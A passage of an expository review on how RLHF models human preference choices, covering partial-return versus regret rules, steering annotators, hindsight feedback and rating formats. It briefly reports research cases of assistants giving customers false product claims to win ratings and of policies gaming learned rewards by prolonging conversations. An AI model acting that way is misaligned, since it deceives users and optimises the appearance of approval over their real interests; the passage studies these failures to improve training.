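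$$\text{regret}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the total reward that the best possible play would collect on average from state $s_t$ onwards. $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the same total if the next action is $a_t$ and the best play follows. Each bracket is zero for a best action and positive for any other. If every action has a certain outcome, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

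$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t+V^*(s_T)\Big].$$

Regret is the total reward attainable from the start of a segment, minus the reward the segment collected and the reward still attainable from its end. The partial-return and regret rules both apply the logistic function to the difference between two segments, so the segment with the higher partial return or the lower regret is more likely to be chosen.

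*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Consider two segments that each start five steps from the goal and last two steps, so both have a partial return of −2. In one, the agent moves two steps closer, leaving three to go, and the regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. In the other, it moves two steps away, leaving seven, and the regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. The partial-return rule predicts that people will split evenly between the segments, while the regret rule predicts that 98% will pick the one that approaches the goal.

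The rules can also favour opposite segments. In another of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while a second car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape incurs a penalty and the approach to the wall has not, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash.

When outcomes depend on luck, people might judge either the decision or the result. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it was a poor decision, so its regret is positive. To distinguish these possibilities, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use another rule, the change in expected return. It adds the segment's rewards to the value of its end state and subtracts the value of its start state. This equals regret with the sign reversed unless luck is involved. A driver who enters a risky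 tunnel and happens to come out near the destination scores well on the change in expected return, whereas regret depends only on whether entering was wise.

### What unlimited choices would reveal under each rule

Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited choices between all possible segments are enough to identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so people rank the optimal segments highest, and those segments show which actions are best in each state. The proof requires only that people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when regrets are equal, so it holds whether or not their choices are noisy.

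Choices based on partial return do not always identify the best policies. If people never err, these choices give only the order of the outcomes, which isn't enough to tell whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a driver can take a safe exit with a reward of 0, or a risky one with a reward of either 11 or −10, each equally likely. The risky exit is better on average, but it would be worse if the win were 9, even though the order of the outcomes would be the same. Choices based on regret distinguish the two cases, because a person who judges by regret ranks both risky outcomes above the safe one when the win is 11 and below it when the win is 9.

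Noisy choices can reveal how much better one option is than another, as Skalse and colleagues showed, but only if people sometimes err. Knox and colleagues simulated ten small grids with a safe exit that gave a reward of 50 and risky exits that gave 1,000 or −50 with equal probability. The learner never found a near-optimal policy from 3,000 choices based on partial return, even when the choices were noisy, but it found one in all ten grids when the choices were based on regret. The noise probably didn't help because a simulated person almost never errs when partial returns differ by hundreds of points.

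Short segments cause a similar problem even when luck plays no part. Suppose an agent can leave a room in one step with a reward of −10, or by a detour of two steps with a reward of −4 each. The detour is better, but it would be worse if its steps had a reward of −6 each. Somebody who compares single steps without error ranks each detour step above the direct step in both cases, so we can't tell the two cases apart from these choices.

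Tasks that can end sooner or later create a more serious ambiguity, which noise does not remove. If a learner adds 2 to the reward for every step, two segments of equal length gain the same amount, so the choices predicted by partial return don't change. But in a task where each step had a reward of -1, the reward is now +1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Under the regret rule, the same addition changes which segments are optimal, so it would change the choices too. Knox and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for the partial return rule, in which the reward after a task ends is fixed at zero and some segments finish early. This assumes that people attach no value to what happens after the task ends, which may be wrong if finishing frees the agent for other useful work.

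Choices between single steps also cannot determine the discount rate under partial return, because a one-step sum has no later rewards to discount. A single step's regret does depend on the discount rate, because it includes the step's future consequences.

These theorems describe what people's choices would reveal if they followed a rule exactly. Whether people do follow it is an empirical question.

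### The delivery experiment

In the 2022 experiment's game, the player drives a van on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination pays 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the task. The researchers described these amounts as dollars and let people practise driving on several maps. They designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route, which makes it a fairly demanding test of a rule that assumes people recognise optimal decisions.

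Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, each three moves long. They could pick either segment, call them the same, or say that they couldn't tell, and the researchers discarded the "couldn't tell" answers. Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 for scoring too low on a quiz about the game and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a segment that hit a sheep. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 answers. Excluding 65% of participants is a lot, but a test with a known reward requires people who understand the reward. The filter doesn't obviously favour either rule, since hitting a sheep is very bad under both.

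The table shows how well each rule predicted answers that the researchers did not use for fitting. The last rule has separate fitted weights for the segment's start-state value, partial return and end-state value. The typical probability, $e^{-\text{loss}}$, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a rule gave to people's actual answers.

| Choice rule | Weights on start value, partial return and end value | Cross-entropy loss | Typical probability |
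|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| Partial return | 0, 1, 0 | 0.620 | 53.8% |
| Segment regret | −1, 1, 1 | 0.573 | 56.4% |
| Fitted weights | −0.53, 1, 0.94 | 0.548 | 57.8% |

Regret clearly predicts the choices better than partial return, but neither predicts them well. Regret removes 17% of the loss from guessing, and partial return removes 11%. No rule could have removed all of it, because an answer of "the same" counts as half a vote for each segment and so adds at least 0.693 to the loss. Some of the remaining loss presumably comes from people answering inconsistently, but with 1,812 answers spread over 1,245 different pairs, few pairs had enough answers to show how much. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules disagree. This sharpened the comparison, but the losses would differ on a random sample of pairs.

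A more direct check supports the main finding. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to pick the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started, which partial return alone can't explain. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test.

The fitted weights suggest that people discounted a segment's starting position only about half as much as the regret rule requires. Suppose one van starts 12 steps from the destination, another starts 4 steps away, and both drive perfectly for two steps. Both have zero regret, so the regret rule predicts an even split. The fitted rule, at its original scale, predicts that about 75% of people will pick the closer van. People seem to favor a segment partly for its better starting position, and a learner that assumes the regret rule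 would wrongly infer that the driving was better.

The researchers also added to each rule a constant chance that a person answers at random, like Christiano and colleagues, who assumed a 10% chance. This did not improve the predictions, so careless answers at a fixed rate don't explain why the rules predict so poorly, at least in this filtered group.

### The policies learned from these choices

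A better prediction matters to a developer only if it leads to a better policy. Knox and colleagues divided the answers into separate training sets of various sizes, used both rules to learn reward functions from each set, and computed the best policy for each reward function. They scored the policies by the true reward, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1, and counted policies scoring above 0.9 as near-optimal.

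With about 180 answers or more, both rules always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret rule usually scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret rule led to near-optimal policies more often. When the researchers tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps, the two rules did equally well at some training sizes and the regret rule did better at the others. So in this task the more accurate rule had a modest benefit, which was mostly to reduce the number of answers required. The task was also easy, because the learner was given the six features that determined the reward and had to estimate only their weights.

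The choice of pairs mattered far more. The researchers had first collected 1,437 answers on pairs in which both segments made the same number of moves before the task ended. With these answers, the regret rule led to a score of 0.999, while the partial-return rule led to −12.7, far worse than random driving. They then collected more pairs to help the partial-return rule, including some in which one segment ended earlier than the other. Removing only the pairs with early endings from the full data returned the partial-return score to −12.7. The ambiguity from the theorem thus also arises with real choices, because without those pairs nothing in the data showed whether an extra move cost money or earned it.

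To calculate regret, the learner must know the best policy under the reward it is still learning, and that policy changes with every adjustment to the reward. Knox and colleagues approximated it from 70 policies computed in advance. This is practical on a small grid, but much harder for a neural network that controls a robot or holds a conversation.

### When a learner mistakes good decisions for rewards

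If people judge by something closer to regret, it is puzzling that methods which assume partial return have worked so well. The 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues offers an explanation. Suppose people choose by regret and the learner fits a function whose sums over each segment predict their choices. The learner takes this function for a reward, but it is really the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

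which is the regret of a single action with the sign reversed. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

A policy can be trained on the exact advantage instead of the true reward without changing which policies are best. The most that any policy can collect is zero, and it collects zero only by choosing a best action every time. This holds at any discount rate. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with $V^*$ as the number attached to each state. Training on the advantage also makes learning easier, because each immediate reward already reflects the long-term consequences of the action. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm improved faster on an advantage function estimated from 100,000 choices than on the true reward.

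But the estimates are not exact, and small errors can accumulate. If the estimated advantages add up to slightly more than zero around some circular route, a policy trained on them will circle forever. If every circular route adds up to less than zero, the policy will end the task as quickly as it can, even when it should continue. The researchers ran 1,080 simulations comparing this mistaken use of the advantages with taking the action that has the highest estimated advantage in each state. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best circular route's total correctly predicted which would do better. Adding segments that continue after the end of the task, with a reward of zero, moved the estimates closer to their correct values but did not remove the bias.

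Taking the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem and needs no further training, but it works only if people choose by regret. An advantage function is also specific to one environment. If a road closes, a driver who knows the reward can plan a new route, but one who follows the old advantages would still try to take the closed road.

### Separating what people want from what they expect

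The regret rule assumes that people know what the best decision is. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this is often false, and that developers build AI systems partly to make decisions that people can't make well. In their example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and compares a move to the left, away from the treasure, with two moves towards it. Somebody who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right will prefer the move to the left. A learner that knows the real layout and assumes the regret rule can explain this choice only by inferring that the person finds something on the left rewarding.

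They propose that people judge segments by the bootstrapped return,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T),$$

where $V(s_T)$ is whatever the person expects to gain after the segment ends, rightly or wrongly. The learner estimates both $r$ and $V$ from the choices. In the example it gives the left edge a high $V$, because the person thinks the treasure is close, while $r$ still rewards only reaching the treasure. The learner can then discard $V$ and plan with its own knowledge of the grid.

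Their main theorem gives conditions under which this separation works. It assumes that some reward function describes the person's preferences over entire futures, and that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. It also assumes that the starting point of this imagined future has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run. Under these assumptions, some pair of $r$ and $V$ describes all of the person's choices between segments. In any such pair, $r$ ranks entire futures as the person would, even if the person's beliefs about the environment are wrong.

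Marklund and Van Roy also worked out which assumptions a learner can safely make with unlimited data.

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Recovers their goals | Can fail | Recovers their goals |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Recovers their goals | Recovers their goals | Recovers their goals |
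| Regret, with false beliefs | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Bootstrapped return | Can fail | Can fail | Recovers their goals |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in the table partly because it includes partial return as a special case, with $V$ equal to zero everywhere. Assuming regret when people choose by partial return can lead to serious errors. For example, staying in a good state might give a reward slightly below 0, moving from there to a bad state a reward of 0, and every step in the bad state a reward of −1. People who compare single steps by partial return would favour moving to the bad state, and a learner that assumes regret would conclude that this move is the best decision.

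This flexibility requires more data. In a simulation on a grid of 25 cells, two artificial people shared a goal, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices from each to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning took longer when the differences in $V$ were larger. Comparing segments that end in the same state speeds up learning because $V$ cancels.

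No people took part in that simulation, but the delivery experiment gives some indirect evidence. Bootstrapped return puts no weight on the start state, and regret puts a weight of −1 on it. The weight fitted to people's choices was −0.53, about midway between the two, though Marklund and Van Roy note that their rule could easily include a term for the start state. Knox and colleagues also tried learning with a version of bootstrapped return that assumes correct beliefs, and regret did at least as well at every training size. But they had taught everyone how the roads worked, so the experiment couldn't test the situation Marklund and Van Roy designed their rule for. An experimenter could test it by teaching half the participants something false about the map.

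Distinguishing goals from expectations matters most when a policy learns to collect the means to a goal without reaching it. A person comparing chess positions may favour capturing the queen only because it usually helps to win, but a learner that assumes choices reflect partial return will treat the capture as valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a simple environment where adding even a small reward for such a means leads to a policy that performs very badly on the true reward. This single example can't show how common such environments are.

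### From taught rewards to chatbots

The delivery experiment shows how people apply a reward that someone has explained to them, on a task with clear rules, rather than how they act on their own values. Participants received \$5 each whatever they chose, so the dollars in the game were part of the instructions, not money they could earn. The experiment can't show how an annotator decides that one goldfish poem is more charming than another, since nobody has told her how much charm is worth. It also can't show whether people judge decisions or results when luck is involved, because actions in the game had certain outcomes.

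The choice between the partial-return and regret rules makes little difference in most language-model training because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, annotators usually judge a single step. Two answers to the same prompt share a start state, so its value cancels when their regrets are compared. If the conversation ends there, no reward remains to be collected after either answer, and the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. Both rules in the experiment also used the same logistic formula and differed only in the quantity they put into it, so the evidence against partial return is not evidence against the Bradley–Terry rule for single answers.

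The difference also matters in conversations with more than one turn. An annotator may prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question only because it will lead to a better answer later. Ouyang and colleagues, like other developers of chatbots, trained the policy as though each reply were a separate task with no later turns. The 2023 paper notes that they gave no reason for this, and that under partial return it means ignoring all later consequences. If annotators judge by regret, the same code is correct, because each score is an advantage that already includes those consequences.

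The interpretations lead to different methods when a developer trains a policy on the total reward over many conversation turns or agent steps. Comparisons of single replies don't determine the zero point of the scores. If the learned scores are slightly positive for most replies, a policy trained on their sum will get more reward by prolonging the conversation, even if no annotator preferred a longer one.

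## Experiments that change how preferences are elicited

When people don't choose by the rule that a learning algorithm assumes, a developer can look for a better rule, as Knox and colleagues did, or keep the rule and change the annotation task until people's choices fit it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the second approach. They argue that no rule will fit people's choices exactly, because people differ and respond to things nobody has modelled. A developer might also want people to follow a particular rule for practical reasons. For example, partial return is simpler to learn from than regret, although it describes people's choices less well.

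### Steering people towards a choice rule

The team used the delivery game, so they again knew the reward they had taught. In each experiment they randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group steered towards one choice rule, and they measured two outcomes. The first is conformity, which is how well the target rule predicts people's choices when it uses the true reward. In the table, it is the share of choices that match the segment the rule ranks higher. The second is whether reward functions learned from the steered group's choices under that rule lead to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's choices.

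| What the researchers changed | Target rule | People (steered / control) | Conformity (control → steered) | Learned rewards, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Displayed the quantity on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Trained people, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
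| Trained people, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Trained people, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Trained people, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| Reworded the question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
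| Reworded the question, random outcomes | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

In the first experiment, the screen showed each segment's partial return, labelled as its "score", or its regret, labelled as its "opportunity cost". Nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but their choices shifted strongly towards the measure they were shown. A developer could not show these numbers in practice, because calculating them requires the reward she is trying to learn, so the experiment shows only how far choices can shift.

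Part of that change comes from a difference in the data. After the first round, the researchers collected extra pairs in which one segment ended early. These make up 46% of the data from the group shown partial return and 41% from the group shown regret, but 21% of the control group's. Such pairs are often easy to predict, because reaching the destination gives a reward of 50. But even if each rule predicted all of them correctly, the different mix of pairs would raise conformity only to about 65% for partial return and 67% for regret, so the displays must account for the rest of the increase.

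The training experiment is closer to something a developer could do. Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. They were also told which reasons for choosing to avoid. For instance, the partial-return group was told not to pick a path because the van looked likely to score more later. Every condition then judged the same 500 pairs, 50 per person. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the trained groups answered which path had the highest "score so far" or "biggest possible final score". The experiment therefore combined training with a new question, which called for a calculation more than a preference.

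The researchers removed and replaced nine of 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups, mostly for poor understanding or inattention, but only one of 11 in the regret group. The control group was therefore more heavily selected for people who understood the game, which probably made its choices more consistent and the measured effect of regret training smaller.

People trained on partial return followed it much more closely than the control group did, yet the rewards learned from their choices were worse. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity about the reward for extra steps, which Knox and colleagues had found in the same game. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a segment that ended early. When the team added 50 artificial pairs in which one van reached the destination early, learning under partial return improved in every condition. This supports their explanation,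 but the labels for those pairs came from the true reward, so the pairs also added correct information that no person had supplied.

A developer cannot teach annotators the true reward of the task she wants to learn about, so the team also tested whether training on one task carries over to another. Participants trained on the delivery game, then learned a second game with different rewards, about flying a spaceship to Earth, and compared segments from it. Training on partial return carried over well, but training on regret did not change conformity.

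Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to focus, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The regret group also rated its ability to work out the quantity lower, at 4.6 out of 7 against 6.0. But 2.4 is near the easy end of the focus scale. A simpler explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that regret already predicted 73% of the control group's choices, leaving less room for improvement. The rewards learned from the regret group's choices were better even though its conformity had not changed, which is harder to explain. The researchers judged this improvement from performance curves, without a statistical test, so it may be due to chance.

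The easiest change is to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised conformity to partial return by about ten points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not raise conformity to regret. The researchers chose both wordings by voting among themselves, so other wordings might work better.

They also tried rewording in a version of the game with luck, where a van that enters a tunnel comes out of another tunnel at random, at no cost. Entering is wise when the destination is far away and unwise when it is close, but the result depends on luck, so regret and the change in expected return can favour different segments. One group answered the decision-making question again, and another answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither question significantly increased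 agreement with the rule it was meant to favour, and the second significantly moved choices towards regret instead. In the control group, the change in expected return predicted 67.8% of choices and regret 65.9%, which is too close to show whether people naturally judge decisions or results.

The significance tests in these experiments overstate the certainty of the results because they treat every choice as independent, although one person made up to 50 of them. If answers from the same person had a correlation of just 0.05, the roughly 440 answers per group in the rewording experiment would be equivalent to about 130 independent ones, and the ten-point effect would no longer be significant. The seven-point effect of regret training would also lose significance, but the effects of partial-return training, which exceed 20 points in both games, would remain significant.

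### What annotators expect the agent to do

The regret rule assumes that people imagine perfect play after each segment ends. An annotator who expects the agent to make mistakes may choose differently. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose a rule that includes this expectation. Leaving out discounting and the noise level, it is

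$$P(1 \succ 2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{segment 1}}A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\text{segment 2}}A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the policy the annotator believes the agent will follow, and $A^{\pi_b}$ is how much better an action is than that policy's usual behaviour. The regret rule is the special case where $\pi_b$ is optimal.

Suppose a safe move leads to a reward of 0, and a risky move leads to a point where the agent can either win 10 or lose 10. An annotator who expects the agent to play perfectly will prefer the risky move. But if the trained agent will pick the losing action more than half the time, the safe move is better, and her choice teaches the agent to make the worse move.

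To test whether such beliefs affect real choices, the researchers recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a self-driving car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and randomly removed eight others to equalise the groups, which left 46 people per group for the final analysis.

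People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes will have the stronger preference for caution 31 percentage points more often than the other person will. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The videos could have changed people's confidence as well as their choices, which would make the remaining answers less comparable between groups.

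It is also unclear whether beliefs about the car caused the difference. After the videos, participants described the car's skills in writing, and GPT-4 rated the descriptions from the crash group lower, so the video probably changed their beliefs. But watching a crash could also make people value safety more in general, whatever they expect of this car.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should ideally judge by the best policy that training on their comparisons could produce, rather than by perfect play. They tested this with simulated annotators in a grid with cliffs, where the agent sometimes moved at random. When it moved at random half the time, policies trained on comparisons from annotators who knew this averaged −7.4, against −8.5 for annotators who assumed a perfect agent. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four error rates tested. At the fourth, where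 the agent moved at random 10% of the time, assuming a perfect agent gave 3.1 and the correct belief only 1.5. Nobody trained a policy on the choices from the driving study, so it is unknown whether an effect of that size would matter.

The researchers suggest telling annotators about an agent's limitations or regularly showing them its current behaviour. The second fits well with collecting fresh labels during training, since annotators then see how the agent currently behaves.

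### Feedback after the outcome

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice straight away has to guess how well it will work out, and the chatbot's answer can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting feedback after the evaluator has seen the consequences. Real consequences can be slow or harmful, so a language model simulates them. The simulation doesn't use the chatbot's answer as evidence about the world, so its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot claims, and the feedback doesn't reward the chatbot for raising false hopes.

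The researchers trained shopping assistants on 10,000 comparisons. The evaluator was a language model playing a customer. It talked to two assistants, decided whether to buy, and said which gave better service. In one version it judged right after the conversations, and in the other it first learned whether its purchases met its requirements.

They then tested the trained assistants on 200 people, each of whom used one assistant in one of ten shopping scenarios. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the products. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature.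 For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Feedback used to train the assistant | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were indistinguishable, although one assistant left its customers much worse off. The drop in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 is especially informative because the same people rated the same conversations, and only the timing and what they knew had changed. In one published example, an assistant trained on immediate feedback told a customer that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although the information it had didn't specify this.

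These results show that people's later ratings track their interests better, but a simulated customer, rather than people, supplied the training feedback. Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer by having 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The majority agreed with it in all ten, but with so few scenarios, the true rate of majority agreement could still be as low as about 70%.

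Evaluators judging in hindsight can also miss errors when they see only part of the outcome. In another published example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant recommended one at \$950 and claimed that no other option qualified, although one at \$770 did. After buying the dishwasher, the customer would see that its racks were adjustable but might never learn about the cheaper one.

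Whether a television has 8K resolution is also a settled fact, while the results of much advice depend on luck. A sensible investment can lose money, and an evaluator who sees only that loss will penalise good advice. Showing evaluators several simulated outcomes for the same advice would reduce this problem, but it would cost more and require accurate probabilities in the simulation.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

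A developer also has to decide whether to ask annotators for scores or comparisons. The two are hard to compare using existing data sets, because those with scores usually contain different prompts and answers from those with comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both for the same answers. For each pair of answers, three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

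Ratings and comparisons largely agreed. The strength of preference between two answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in their helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators favoured one of them overall in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons capture differences that a five-point scale misses.

The researchers trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on each format and tested them on the original RewardBench. A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the comparisons scored 91.5%, and using the strength of each preference raised this to 92.7%. The improved version multiplies each pair's loss by $m$, which is 1 for a slight preference and 3 for a strong one:

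$$-m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Using $m$ as a margin instead, as in Padmakumar and colleagues' loss, gave no overall improvement. Training first on ratings and then on comparisons with the weighted loss gave 93.7%. With 2,985 test items, the difference between 93.0% and 92.7% is well within what chance could produce, so neither format was clearly better.

The study used the same answers in both formats but did not randomise the format. Every annotator rated both answers before comparing them, and someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 will probably prefer the first, which may partly explain the correlation of 0.90. The filtering also removed the cases where the formats might differ most. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgements, then dropped pairs where even those three differed widely or averaged to no preference.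 On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The increase came from discarding disagreement, so it doesn't show that comparisons are more reliable for contested answers.

### Choosing for oneself or teaching a machine

Annotators may also answer differently because they know that an AI system will learn from them. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Some participants knew that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, people changed their responses so that the AI would learn to propose fair splits, even when they would not benefit from its training.

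Rejecting an unfair offer costs the participant money, so these choices show people giving up something to teach a norm. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, this study and a 2025 study by the same three researchers show that people sometimes override their own judgements to instil norms in a learning system. Such choices mislead a developer who wants to predict what users will accept for themselves, but they may be better evidence than ordinary choices of how people think an AI should behave. RLHF annotators usually know that they are training a system, but the standard choice rules have no term for this.

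Participants who had trained an AI also kept responding in the new way when they later played again, even though they knew they were no longer training one.

### Whether steering changes the reward

One objection to all these interventions is that they shape preferences instead of measuring them. The objection is strongest for training, where a developer tells annotators how to choose and then treats their choices as evidence of what they value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants trained in the delivery game how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The regret group averaged 6.3 but the partial-return group averaged only 4.2, so many people followed a rule they did not fully accept.

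The researchers reply that their interventions change how people use their reward function when choosing, without changing the reward function itself. Everyone in their experiments learned the same reward and passed a test on it. Training on partial return also made people's choices fit the regret rule worse than the control group's did. This counts against the idea that the interventions simply taught people the game better, because a better understanding should have made the steered groups' choices fit both rules better. Still, the reward stayed fixed mainly because the researchers had specified it. They did not measure what participants valued after the steering, and participants had little reason to hold their own views about how much a coin was worth in a driving game.

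The reply is harder to check when nobody knows the reward. Suppose two segments start in the same place. One collects a coin worth 1 but ends in a position worth 3 less than the other's. The regret rule predicts that 12% of people will pick the segment with the coin, since $\sigma(1-3)\approx 0.12$. If a new question makes people follow partial return, 73% will pick it, since $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. The same 73% would pick it if people still followed the regret rule but the new question made the coin seem worth 4. In the delivery game, the researchers know that a coin is worth 1, but a developer who sees only the choices cannot tell which change took place.

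Researchers can run a partial check without knowing the reward. If outcomes are certain and two segments share both a start and an end, the difference in their regrets equals the difference in their partial returns under any reward function. Steering people from one rule to the other should leave their choices on these pairs unchanged. If most people switch from one segment to the other, the change of rule alone can't explain it. A change in noise can't either, because noise only moves choice rates towards or away from 50%. The switch would suggest that the reward has changed or that people were following neither rule. Stable choices would be reassuring only about the events in those segments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have released their data, so others could look for suitable pairs.

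For single chatbot answers, this check counts against the reply. Two goldfish poems written for the same prompt have the same start and, in a one-turn conversation, the same end, so there is no difference between partial return and regret that a new question could exploit. If asking "Which poem shows better craft?" changes which poem people pick, it has changed either what they value in a poem or how strongly some bias affects them, and we cannot tell which from the choices alone.

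A developer can at least test whether the influence lasts. She could steer a random half of her annotators, ask everyone the neutral question about new items a week later, and compare the two halves' answers. A lasting difference would mean that the intervention had changed more than how people answered one question. The ultimatum game experiments and the choice-blindness studies with swapped faces make this a realistic concern. If the difference disappeared, the developer would still have to decide which set of answers to train on, because the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", is also a wording that someone chose.

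## Learning the choice rule from large behavioural experiments

The driving-game experiments tested a few candidate formulas on a few thousand choices at most. Psychologists have far larger datasets of people choosing between options whose payoffs the researchers set. A developer could use these datasets to learn how people turn rewards into choices, then run the learned rule in reverse to infer the rewards behind other choices.

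### Running a choice rule in reverse

Suppose Ana values a weekend trip at exactly \$100. She can have either \$8 in cash or a ticket with a 5% chance of winning the trip. The ticket is worth \$5 on average, but Ana overweights small probabilities and treats 5% as if it were 10%, so to her the ticket is worth \$10. If she chooses by a logistic rule that halves the difference in dollars, the probability that she takes the ticket is

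$$\sigma\big(0.5\,(0.10\times 100-8)\big)=\sigma(1)\approx 0.73 .$$

A learner sees Ana take the ticket in 73% of such choices. It knows the logistic rule and how noisy she is, but it assumes that she goes by expected value, the average payoff. It therefore looks for the value $v$ that satisfies

$$0.5\,(0.05\,v-8)=1,$$

and concludes that the trip is worth \$200 to her. An assistant relying on this estimate would pay \$150 for the trip on her behalf and leave her \$50 worse off. A learner that used the correct weight would replace 0.05 with 0.10 and get \$100.

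More choices about the same ticket wouldn't help, because they depend only on the product of the weight and the value. Choices at other probabilities can at least reveal the problem. If Ana treats a 50% chance as 45%, the same learner will infer from her choices about 50% tickets that the trip is worth \$90, which contradicts its first estimate.

Experiments with cash prizes go further, because the researcher knows the size of the prize. If people are indifferent between \$10 and a 5% chance of \$100, and value money in proportion to its amount, they must be giving the 5% chance a weight of 10%. The developer can use this weight to work out what the trip is worth to Ana, provided that people weight chances of winning trips and cash in the same way.

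### What ten thousand gambles show

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced choices13k, then the largest public data set of risky choices. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, made 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. Each problem was a choice between two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people, gives an example with two machines. Machine A offers a 95% chance of winning \$26 and a 5% chance of losing \$1. Machine B offers a 95% chance of winning \$21 and a 5% chance of winning \$23. A pays more on average (\$24.65 against \$21.10) but carries a small risk of a loss.

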